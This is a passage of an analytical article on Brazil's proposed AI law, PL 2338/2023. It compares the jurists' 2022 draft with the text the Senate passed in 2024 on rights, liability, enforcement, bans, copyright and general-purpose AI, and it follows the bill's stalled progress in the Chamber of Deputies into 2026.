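Article 12 forbids systems that may lead to direct or indirect discrimination. The characteristics it lists include race, gender, disability, geographic origin and socioeconomic class. The ban also covers the use of apparently neutral criteria that put a group at a disadvantage. Organisations may still treat people differently if they can show a reasonable and legitimate justification.

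Lenders would rely heavily on that exception, because income affects both a borrower's ability to repay and their social class. The article's heading also mentions a right to the correction of bias, but its text has no procedure for getting bias corrected. An affected person would have to complain to the authority, go to court or use the right to contest a decision. Article 6 allows both individual and collective actions.

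### Do universal rights undercut the risk-based approach?

Bruno Magrani and Dora Kaufman recommended at the hearings that regulation concentrate on high-risk uses, according to the Senado Federal's final report. Granting rights at every risk level seems to work against that aim, since even the maker of a harmless product has to answer requests.

Ivar Hartmann, a law professor at Insper, told the commission that it did not have to choose between regulating risks and granting rights. José Renato Laranjeira, of the research group LAPIN, also favoured combining the two, in a law that covered all systems but set stricter requirements for some. The jurists adopted this approach, and the thresholds for contestation and human review address much of the objection. The right to an explanation is harder to defend because it has no threshold. A user could demand individual reasons for every advertisement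 on a website. The authority can regulate the procedure, but the draft does not clearly let it exempt trivial results.

### Who pays for damage

Article 27 requires a supplier or operator that causes damage to repair it in full, however autonomous the system is. A firm cannot escape by arguing that the machine acted on its own. The damage may be financial or moral, and individual or collective. The draft then divides systems into two groups:

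- **High-risk and excessive-risk systems:** strict liability, with each supplier or operator paying in proportion to its part in the damage.
- **All other systems:** presumed fault, so the defendant must prove that it was not at fault.

Gastaldo (2025), in *Responsabilidade civil por danos causados por sistemas de inteligência artificial*, explains that victims must prove their damage and its cause under both rules. A company facing presumed fault can win by showing that it took proper care, but under strict liability that is not enough.

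Under Article 28, suppliers and operators are not liable if they prove that they did not release, use or profit from the system, or that the damage came solely from the victim, a third party or an unforeseeable event outside their business. There is no exemption for dangers that nobody could have discovered when the system was released. The supplier of a high-risk system would have to pay for damage from such dangers, while the supplier of a lower-risk system could argue that it was not at fault.

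Proving causation may be harder than proving fault. Mulholland (2026), in *A responsabilidade civil por danos em decorrência do desenvolvimento, aplicação e uso*, points out that victims often cannot show how a system reached its result or which company was responsible. She suggests that courts could presume causation if the defendant created a risk and the victim suffered harm typical of that risk. The draft has no such presumption for high-risk systems, although their compulsory logs and documentation could provide evidence.

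### Example: a refused loan

Suppose a self-employed baker asks a bank for a loan to buy an oven, and the bank's scoring software rejects her application. The bank is the operator, the software company is the supplier, and credit scoring is on the high-risk list. Assume for now that the Consumer Defence Code does not apply, because the loan is for her business.

The bank should have told her about the software before she applied. She asks for an explanation, and the bank replies within 15 days. The software had counted a debt she had already repaid and marked her down for her postcode. She has the debt record corrected and contests the use of the postcode, which may be a proxy for race or social class. She then asks for human review, and a loan officer approves the loan.

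By then she has borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, which will cost her an extra R$10,000. She sues both companies. She need not prove that either was careless, but she must show that accurate scoring would have got her the loan in time. If the court attributes 60% of the damage to the bank's old data and 40% to the software's use of postcodes, the bank owes her R$6,000 and the software company R$4,000. The bank might blame a credit bureau for the old record, but it would have to prove that the bureau alone caused the damage.

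In another version of this example, the software only checks that applicants' documents are complete and does not score applicants. It misreads the baker's tax form and closes her application. This use is probably not high-risk, although she could argue that the software controls access to an essential service. She can still demand an explanation and human review, because the result affects her significantly. In court, however, the companies can avoid paying by proving that they were not at fault, for example with records showing that they had tested the software properly on such forms.

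If the loan in the scoring software example were instead for her kitchen at home, consumer law would apply, because Article 29 keeps the Code's own liability rules. Liability would again be strict, but also joint, so she could claim the full R$10,000 from either company and leave them to divide the cost. *Inteligência artificial e direito* (Polla, 2025) explains that the Code also covers the software's developers. The same rules would apply to the document checker, since they do not depend on AI risk classes.

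| Version of the case | Can the companies escape by proving care? | Whom can she sue for the full amount? |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk scoring, business loan | No | Neither alone; each pays its share |
| Document checker, business loan | Yes | The draft does not specify |
| Consumer loan, either system | No | Either company |

An individual lawsuit may also fail to address the wider harm. Mulholland gives the example of a lending system that consistently refuses loans to people of a particular ethnic origin. Each refusal may look minor and be hard to trace to a cause, but together they do serious damage. The draft's provision for collective actions and collective damage would help here.

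### The dispute over strict liability

PL 21/2020 would have required most victims not covered by consumer law to prove fault. Lawyers were already divided over this before the commission began its hearings. Gastaldo recounts that in October 2021 a group of jurists warned the Senate in an open letter that victims would find it practically impossible to prove fault. In February 2022 another group argued against strict liability, saying it would discourage investment in AI.

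At the hearings, speakers for the banking federation and the technology association Brasscom supported fault-based liability with the burden of proof on the defendant. The jurists accepted this only for systems that are not high-risk. The draft does not include Hartmann's proposal to exempt companies from strict liability if they followed specific good practices.

Several specialists in civil liability, however, advised the commission to leave the subject out of the bill. Anderson Schreiber and Mulholland argued that existing law could deal with AI and that liability was too complex for a general bill. By 2026 Mulholland was defending the jurists' two rules. She argues that companies expecting to pay for damage have a reason to assess risks and document their decisions in advance. She considers the later removal of these rules a setback.

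Gastaldo remains closer to the earlier view. Brazil's Civil Code already imposes strict liability for activities that are risky by nature, and the Consumer Defence Code protects bystanders as well as customers. The state is also strictly liable for the acts of its agents, so someone police wrongly arrest after a facial recognition error does not need to prove fault. Polla likewise thinks existing civil law is adequate, but concedes that the jurists' draft was more predictable than the Senate's later version because it fixed the rule for each risk class in advance. That predictability is the draft's main advantage, since a rejected job applicant, for example, would not have to persuade a judge that recruitment software is a risky activity.

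The objection about investment is harder to settle. Gastaldo summarises the lawyer Eduarda Chacon Rosas's argument that strict liability obstructs research, weakens Brazilian companies against foreign competitors, and favours large firms over start-ups. He replies that businesses have for decades spread the cost of accidents among their customers by including it in their prices. In his view, the critics' real complaint is about the number of regulatory duties in the bills.

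His reply is persuasive for companies that sell to consumers, because they are already strictly liable. It is weaker for a start-up with a new product, which cannot estimate the likely damage or spread the cost over many customers. The jurists accepted that burden for the sake of victims. According to the Senado Federal's transcript, Filipe Medon said after the vote that they had wanted to prevent "shields of immunity".

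### An authority without a name

Under Article 32, the executive would designate a federal authority to enforce the law. The authority would issue rules, inspect companies and public bodies, impose penalties, and negotiate settlements. It would also hear complaints against operators that had failed to resolve them in time. Regulators for banking, health and other sectors would keep their powers, and the authority would coordinate with them through a permanent forum.

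The enforcement arrangement was a compromise. According to the Senado Federal's final report, most speakers who addressed enforcement favoured regulation by sector, although some of them wanted a central coordinator. Hartmann called for an independent agency for AI. Virgílio Almeida, a computer scientist, doubted that a new agency could recruit enough qualified staff, and Crisleine Yamaji of the banking federation worried that banks might face double supervision. Mendes explained that somebody had to receive the impact assessments, update the high-risk list and check that companies met their duties.

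She did not explain why the draft left the authority unnamed. One likely reason is that Brazil's constitution lets only the president propose bills that create federal executive bodies. The commission could still have included guarantees of independence, such as fixed terms for directors, but the draft has none. Raquel Lima Saraiva, of the research institute IP.rec, had wanted a council not subservient to whichever body housed it. Many speakers had also asked for a committee with seats for business, universities and civil society. The draft provides for public consultations and hearings on new rules but does not give these groups seats.

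The draft also sets no deadline for choosing the authority, although the law would take effect one year after publication. If no authority had been chosen by then, people could still go to court, but there would be no authority to receive incident reports or impose fines.

### Incidents, codes and penalties

Article 31 requires suppliers and operators to report serious security incidents to the authority, whatever the system's risk class. These include danger to life, interruptions to critical infrastructure, serious damage to property or the environment, and serious violations of fundamental rights. The authority sets a reasonable deadline for reporting and can order measures to limit the harm.

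Article 30 encourages companies and their associations to write codes of good practice covering matters such as technical standards, complaints and internal supervision. The authority may approve these codes. Following one voluntarily can count as a sign of good faith when the authority decides on a penalty, but it does not remove liability for damage.

The possible penalties under article 36 are:

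- a warning
- a fine of up to R$50 million per infraction, and for private companies no more than 2% of their group's revenue in Brazil in the previous year, excluding taxes
- publication of the infraction
- exclusion from the draft's regulatory sandboxes for up to five years
- partial or total suspension of the system, temporarily or permanently
- a ban on processing particular databases

For a group with R$1 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is R$20 million. Above R$2.5 billion in revenue, the fine is capped at R$50 million, so a group with R$10 billion would risk at most 0.5% of its revenue per infraction. Suspension could therefore worry the largest companies more than a fine. For excessive-risk systems, the authority must impose at least a fine and, if the offender is a company or other organisation, suspend some or all of its activities.

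### Sandboxes and data mining

A regulatory sandbox lets companies test a product under a regulator's supervision. Applicants must show that their project is innovative and offers some improvement, such as lower costs or greater safety, and must plan for the end of the test. The authority can restrict or stop the test. Article 41 keeps participants liable for any damage to others. However, the draft does not specify which duties the authority may relax, so companies cannot tell from it how much they would gain by taking part.

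Article 42 lets research organisations, news organisations, museums, archives and libraries copy works for text and data mining without infringing copyright. They may use only as much as they need, and their aim must not be simply to reproduce or display the originals. The copying must not compete with the normal exploitation of the works or unjustifiably harm the owners' economic interests. The organisations must keep the copies secure and delete them when they are no longer needed. The LGPD still applies to any personal data in the material.

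Other organisations, including commercial developers, may mine works for "analytical activities" if they meet the same conditions, have lawful access and do not communicate the works to the public. It is unclear whether this covers training a system that generates text or images. The explanatory statement limits the exception to uses without "expressive" purposes, but the article does not contain that word. A developer could argue that training is only analysis, and a publisher could answer that the system's output competes with its books.

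## From the report to PL 2338/2023 and the Senate vote

The jurists' draft had no legal standing until Senator Pacheco filed it as a bill on 3 May 2023. He changed very little. An English translation of the filed text, AGORA's *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), has the same rights, bans and high-risk purposes as the draft, under the same article numbers. The later chapters cover the same subjects, and both texts have 45 articles. Senator Eduardo Gomes, the bill's rapporteur, wrote in his *Parecer* (2024) that the bill used the draft "to a large extent".

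Filing a new bill made more difference to the procedure. A senator's bill starts in the Senate, so Pacheco's choice moved the final vote in Congress from the Chamber, where PL 21/2020 had started, to the Senate.

### One committee for all the AI bills

On 15 August 2023 the Senate created the CTIA, a temporary committee, at Pacheco's request. Carlos Viana chaired it, and Gomes was rapporteur. The committee took over every AI bill in the Senate. By June 2024 there were ten, including the three that the jurists had set out to replace and newer proposals on images of dead people, AI in advertising, and AI tools for doctors, lawyers and judges. The Senate later separated two of the bills from the group. Pacheco's bill became the main text, and passing it would mean shelving the rest, including the Chamber's PL 21/2020.

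The committee heard 83 speakers in 14 sessions in October and November 2023, by Gomes's count, and another 16 spoke at a debate in the plenary. The speakers included members of the jurists' commission. The sessions also covered agriculture, one of the industries that Ramos thought the jurists had neglected.

Gomes presented a preliminary text on 24 April 2024 and took comments until 9 May, according to Mondaq's *Senate Commission Presents Substitute for Artificial Intelligence Act*. ITS Rio (2024), the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, replied that participation had lacked diversity because Congress had relied on hearings and technical notes. Brazil had held structured public consultations for the Marco Civil and the LGPD. Gomes answered such criticism in his June report, saying that the Senate receives contributions, analyses them and decides, but does not publish them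 on a digital platform as a public consultation would. He thought this was still democratic, although he was open to changing the rules later. His answer defends the Senate's right to decide, but it doesn't help outsiders find out which contributions changed the text.

Formal reports followed on 7 and 18 June, and a revised version on 4 July. The committee was due to vote on 9 July but postponed the decision after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. It held one more hearing, on self-regulation and good practice, on 4 September. The speakers included the National Confederation of Industry (CNI) and a Washington association of technology companies, according to Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023). The next text appeared only on 28 November. By then the committee was well past its original deadline, which the Senate extended five times, according to Covington's *Key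 Votes Expected on Brazil's Artificial Intelligence Legal Framework* (2024).

### What each side wanted

The news site Brasil de Fato reported that the CNI, Google and Meta were still resisting the bill at the start of December. Many of the senators' amendments aimed to reduce the burden on companies, and the November text accepted many of these. It made the preliminary assessment voluntary and dropped a requirement that companies appoint someone responsible for AI governance. It also exempted research, development and testing before release, except tests in real conditions.

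In the *Complementação de Voto* that accompanied this text, Gomes called the new version more "pro-innovation". He said it relied more on rules and checks after a system's release and less on duties set in advance. He also distanced it from Europe's precautionary approach, citing Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness. Covington nevertheless described the bill as modelled on the EU's AI Act. Both descriptions are partly right, because the bill kept the risk classes but lightened several duties.

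Some of the reasons Gomes gave are weak. He removed large scale as a criterion for adding high-risk uses, arguing that most AI systems are trained on large amounts of data. But the jurists' criterion concerned how widely and how often a system was used, not the amount of training data. Gomes also rejected an amendment deleting the preliminary assessment on the grounds that the procedure was important for classifying risk, although the same text made it optional.

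In April 2024, organisations from music, film, publishing, drama and journalism asked senators for copyright provisions to protect creators, in a letter published by Pro-Música Brasil (2024). The copyright committee of Brazil's bar association joined them. The jurists had included an exception for text and data mining, and the campaign was partly an attempt to reverse it.

The government made the bill a priority, according to Covington. Its data protection authority, the ANPD, wanted a larger role. The ANPD's *Análise preliminar do Projeto de Lei 2.338/2023* supported regulatory sandboxes if they promoted responsible innovation, and argued that the agency's work on privacy made it a "key authority" for AI.

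Digital rights groups had asked for more bans in 2023, and the Senate adopted some of their proposals. It banned autonomous weapons and systems that assess whether an individual is likely to commit a crime. It classified emotion recognition as high-risk, although the groups had wanted to ban it.

### The deal of December 2024

The hardest dispute was over online content, a subject the jurists had barely touched. The November text classed systems that recommend content as high-risk if they operated on a large scale, aimed to maximise the time people spent online, and could seriously endanger free expression, access to information or other rights. This was clearly aimed at social media feeds. The text also let regulators classify other uses as high-risk if they threatened "information integrity", which it defined as the result of an environment that provides reliable, diverse and accurate information.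 Opposition senators saw a danger of censorship.

A deal between the government and the opposition allowed the committee to approve the bill on 5 December without a recorded vote, according to Brasil de Fato. Gomes listed the final changes in Senado Federal's *24ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024). He removed the entry on internet platforms, saying it was too general and technically imprecise. He also cut the criterion on information integrity and an article that applied that concept to generative AI. A new article 77 guards against readings of the law that would restrict free expression.

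One of these cuts went further than the argument for it. A week earlier, Gomes had added threats to free expression to the criteria for high risk, to protect that right. The deal deleted the whole criterion, so regulators can no longer cite a danger to free expression as a separate reason for adding a use to the high-risk list. Information integrity remains among the law's foundations and definitions, and its inclusion there may influence judges. Gomes also rejected an amendment on a similar theme and kept the end of article 42 because it concerns the reporting of serious incidents, so companies may still have to report serious harm to information integrity.

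Gomes rejected earlier amendments to protect workers, which had proposed human review of automated decisions affecting workers' rights, safety rules for platform work, and protection for people who help to produce AI systems. He kept a guideline on training programmes, and said that the text offered minimum guarantees and that the executive should develop the policy. The jurists had deliberately left AI's wider effects on employment out of their 2022 draft, so most of the rejected protections had never been in it. The November version did remove one protection that the jurists had included, the coverage of task allocation in the high-risk entry on employment.

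Gomes thanked the banking federation, São Paulo's industrial federation, broadcasters and Coalizão Direitos na Rede for supporting the text, and said the CNI had indicated "convergence" with it. He also thanked Mendes. Support from both banks and digital rights groups suggests a real compromise, though Gomes had an interest in making the agreement sound broad.

The plenary approved the bill on 10 December. Senators had proposed 45 more amendments in plenary, but one senator withdrew 14 and Gomes rejected the other 31. The party leaders dropped their requests for separate votes. The vote was again symbolic, so there is no count, but Senado Federal records four senators against: Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta. The Senate archived the seven other bills it was still considering alongside this one, including PL 21/2020.

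### The two texts compared

The plenary adjusted only the wording of article 44, so the Senate passed what was in substance the committee's version. The final text, Senado Federal (2024), replaces "supplier" in the jurists' draft with "developer", and "operator" with *aplicador*, or "deployer". It also adds distributors, who had no clear place in that draft.

| Element | Jurists' draft, 2022 | Senate text, 2024 |
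|---|---|---|
| Forbidden uses | Harmful subliminal techniques; exploiting vulnerable groups; social scoring by the state | Harmful manipulation and exploitation; social scoring by the state; predicting individual offending; autonomous weapons; making or spreading child sexual abuse material |
| Live biometric identification in public | Police use only under a separate federal law and with a judge's authorisation | Banned, with four exceptions |
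| High-risk list | 14 purposes, which the authority can extend | 12 purposes, which regulators can specify and extend |
| Preliminary assessment | Compulsory for every system | Voluntary, with possible benefits |
| Algorithmic impact assessment | Compulsory for high risk, with no deadline | Compulsory for high risk, before release |
| Explanation | For any system | For high-risk systems |
| Contestation and human review | For any system with significant effects | For high-risk systems |
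| Liability | Strict for high and excessive risk; presumed fault for the rest | Set by existing law, with no fixed rule for each risk class |
| Authority | A federal body for the executive to choose | The ANPD, coordinating a national system of regulators |
| General-purpose AI | No separate set of duties | Specific duties where there is systemic risk |
| Copyright | Exception for text and data mining, including some commercial analysis | Narrower exception; right to refuse; payment for commercial use |

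The longer list of banned uses has some large gaps. Article 1 excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence, so the ban on autonomous weapons does not seem to cover the armed forces, the most likely users. The ban on predicting crime applies to assessments of individuals or groups, so police could still search large data sets for criminal patterns and behavioural profiles, which the bill classes as high-risk.

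The rule on live facial recognition looks stricter than the jurists' version but would probably allow more, because its exceptions apply without a separate federal law. In the November text, they cover:

- gathering evidence in a criminal case, with a judge's prior authorisation and if no other means are available
- finding victims or missing people, or responding to a serious and immediate threat to someone's life or safety
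- crimes in progress that carry a prison sentence of more than two years, with immediate notice to a judge
- recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants or other court-ordered restrictions

Immediate notice solves the problem that Azevedo and colleagues had identified with crimes in progress. The exception for warrants is much broader. A city with a long list of wanted people could argue for scanning crowds every day, although the text requires each use to be proportionate and strictly necessary. Senator Mecias de Jesus had wanted to delete the rule. Gomes refused because such systems make mistakes, especially about marginalised people.

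**High-risk uses.** Several entries became narrower. Education systems count as high-risk only if they are a determining factor in admission or academic progress, or if they monitor students for purposes other than security. Medical tools count only if they pose a relevant risk to health. A system that performs a limited procedural task, or does not influence the result, is not high-risk. This helps the supplier of a harmless booking tool, for whom the jurists had provided no exemption. A company can also petition the regulators to confirm that its system is not high-risk.

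Mendes had wanted a closed list for certainty. Gomes argued that an open one would keep up with technology and prevent companies from gaining an unfair advantage from unlisted risky uses. The jurists had also let the authority add uses, so the two lists differ less in practice than the terms suggest. The larger change is that each sector's regulator now decides much of what the entries mean.

The jurists gave people a right to an explanation from any AI system. The Senate kept only three rights at every risk level: being told when one is dealing with AI, privacy, and non-discrimination. This answers the objection that a website might have to explain every advertisement, but it also makes people's other rights, including the right to an explanation, depend on the high-risk list.

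The jurists' list of high-risk systems named credit scoring, but the Senate's does not. The baker whose bank refused her a loan could use the AI law to demand an explanation or human review only if a regulator added credit scoring to the list or a court treated a business loan as an essential private service. She could still use the LGPD if the decision was fully automated. Even for high-risk systems, the Senate's text replaces the 15-day deadline for companies to answer with a "reasonable" period, and trade secrets expressly limit what they must reveal. Human supervision is not compulsory if it would take disproportionate effort, but the company must then find an effective alternative.

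The Senate removed the jurists' two liability rules. Dannemann's *Approval of the Artificial Intelligence bill by the Brazilian Senate* (2024) refers to "different civil liability regimes", meaning that liability depends on the law governing each relationship. Consumers can still rely on strict liability under the Consumer Defence Code, but a business customer might have to argue in court over which regime applies. The jurists' fixed classes would have avoided this uncertainty.

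The bill creates a National System for the Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). The ANPD would coordinate it, as Tersandro Vilela reported for the news site BSB Capital, so the bill settles a question that the jurists had left to the executive. Other regulators would keep control of their own sectors, and the ANPD would step in directly only where no sector regulator exists. This should reassure banks that feared double supervision, but it could also produce different rules for similar systems if, for example, the banking and health regulators took different views of the same risk. Gomes rejected seats for business confederations in the SIA because it was meant to coordinate public bodies, not represent interest groups.

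### General-purpose AI and copyright

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the day before the jurists approved their report. Their draft mentioned general-purpose systems but regulated them mainly according to the purposes the supplier had indicated. This approach works badly for a model that customers can use to write advertisements, screen job applicants or give medical advice.

The Senate's text defines general-purpose systems as those built on models that are trained on large databases and can perform a wide variety of tasks. It defines generative AI separately, as models designed to produce or substantially alter text, images, audio, video or software code. Developers' specific duties, such as writing documentation and instructions that companies using their model can understand, depend on whether the model poses "systemic risk". The text defines this as possible harmful effects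 from such systems that significantly affect individual and social fundamental rights. The definition has no numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used in training, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model qualifies.

A deployer or distributor that substantially modifies a system, or changes its purpose, takes on the developer's duties. If a hospital turned a general chatbot into a diagnostic tool, it would legally become the developer of that tool. Some senators wanted to exclude simple changes of purpose, but Gomes replied that a new purpose alone can change the level of risk. Systems that generate content must also mark it so others can check its origin, as far as the technology allows.

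The artists won much of what they had asked for on copyright. The exception in Gomes's text requires lawful access and a non-commercial aim, according to Congresso em Foco's *Parecer de regulamentação da inteligência artificial busca proteger direitos autorais*. In other cases, owners can forbid the use of their works. A developer that trains a commercial system on protected works must pay the owners. The jurists' exception did not require payment.

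The text is still a compromise for creators. In a presentation to deputies in September 2025, published by Câmara dos Deputados, the Culture Ministry pointed out that copyright law already requires the owner's permission before use. The bill doesn't require permission for training, but it lets owners opt out under article 64 and gives them payment under article 65. A songwriter who didn't know a company was using her songs could not opt out in time, or claim payment until she found out.

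### In the Chamber of Deputies

The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber on 17 March 2025, more than three months after the vote. On 29 April the Chamber referred it to a special committee, according to a Senate transcript. Luisa Canziani chaired the committee, and Aguinaldo Ribeiro was its rapporteur. The committee held twelve hearings, after which deputies waited for Ribeiro's report.

On 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, postponed the vote. Ribeiro was still writing his text, and Motta wanted an agreement with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. This was sensible because the Senate votes again after the Chamber, and without an agreement senators could reject the deputies' changes and restore the 2024 text. The vote was postponed again in July.

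The copyright provisions were among those at risk. In July, *Indicação 76/2026* (2026), from the Institute of Brazilian Lawyers (IAB), discussed the possibility that the Chamber would delete articles 62 to 66, the whole section on authors' rights. The IAB had joined the artists' appeal to senators two years earlier. Without the section, the dispute over AI training would fall under existing copyright law, which requires permission but was not written with AI in mind.

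Sobreira (2026) reports in *Relator do PL da IA pede prioridade para projeto que incentiva investimentos* that Ribeiro asked Congress to prioritise a separate proposal encouraging investment in data centres, another contested subject, but ruled out adding those incentives to PL 2338/2023. In the Senate, Gomes had similarly rejected special tax-free zones for AI data centres because he feared they would hurt Brazilian equipment makers.

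By August, deputies were campaigning for the October elections. PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026) reported that Ribeiro was still the rapporteur and was arguing that Brazil should not miss its chance in the digital economy. On 1 October 2026 the bill was still pending in the Chamber, with 37 other bills attached to it.
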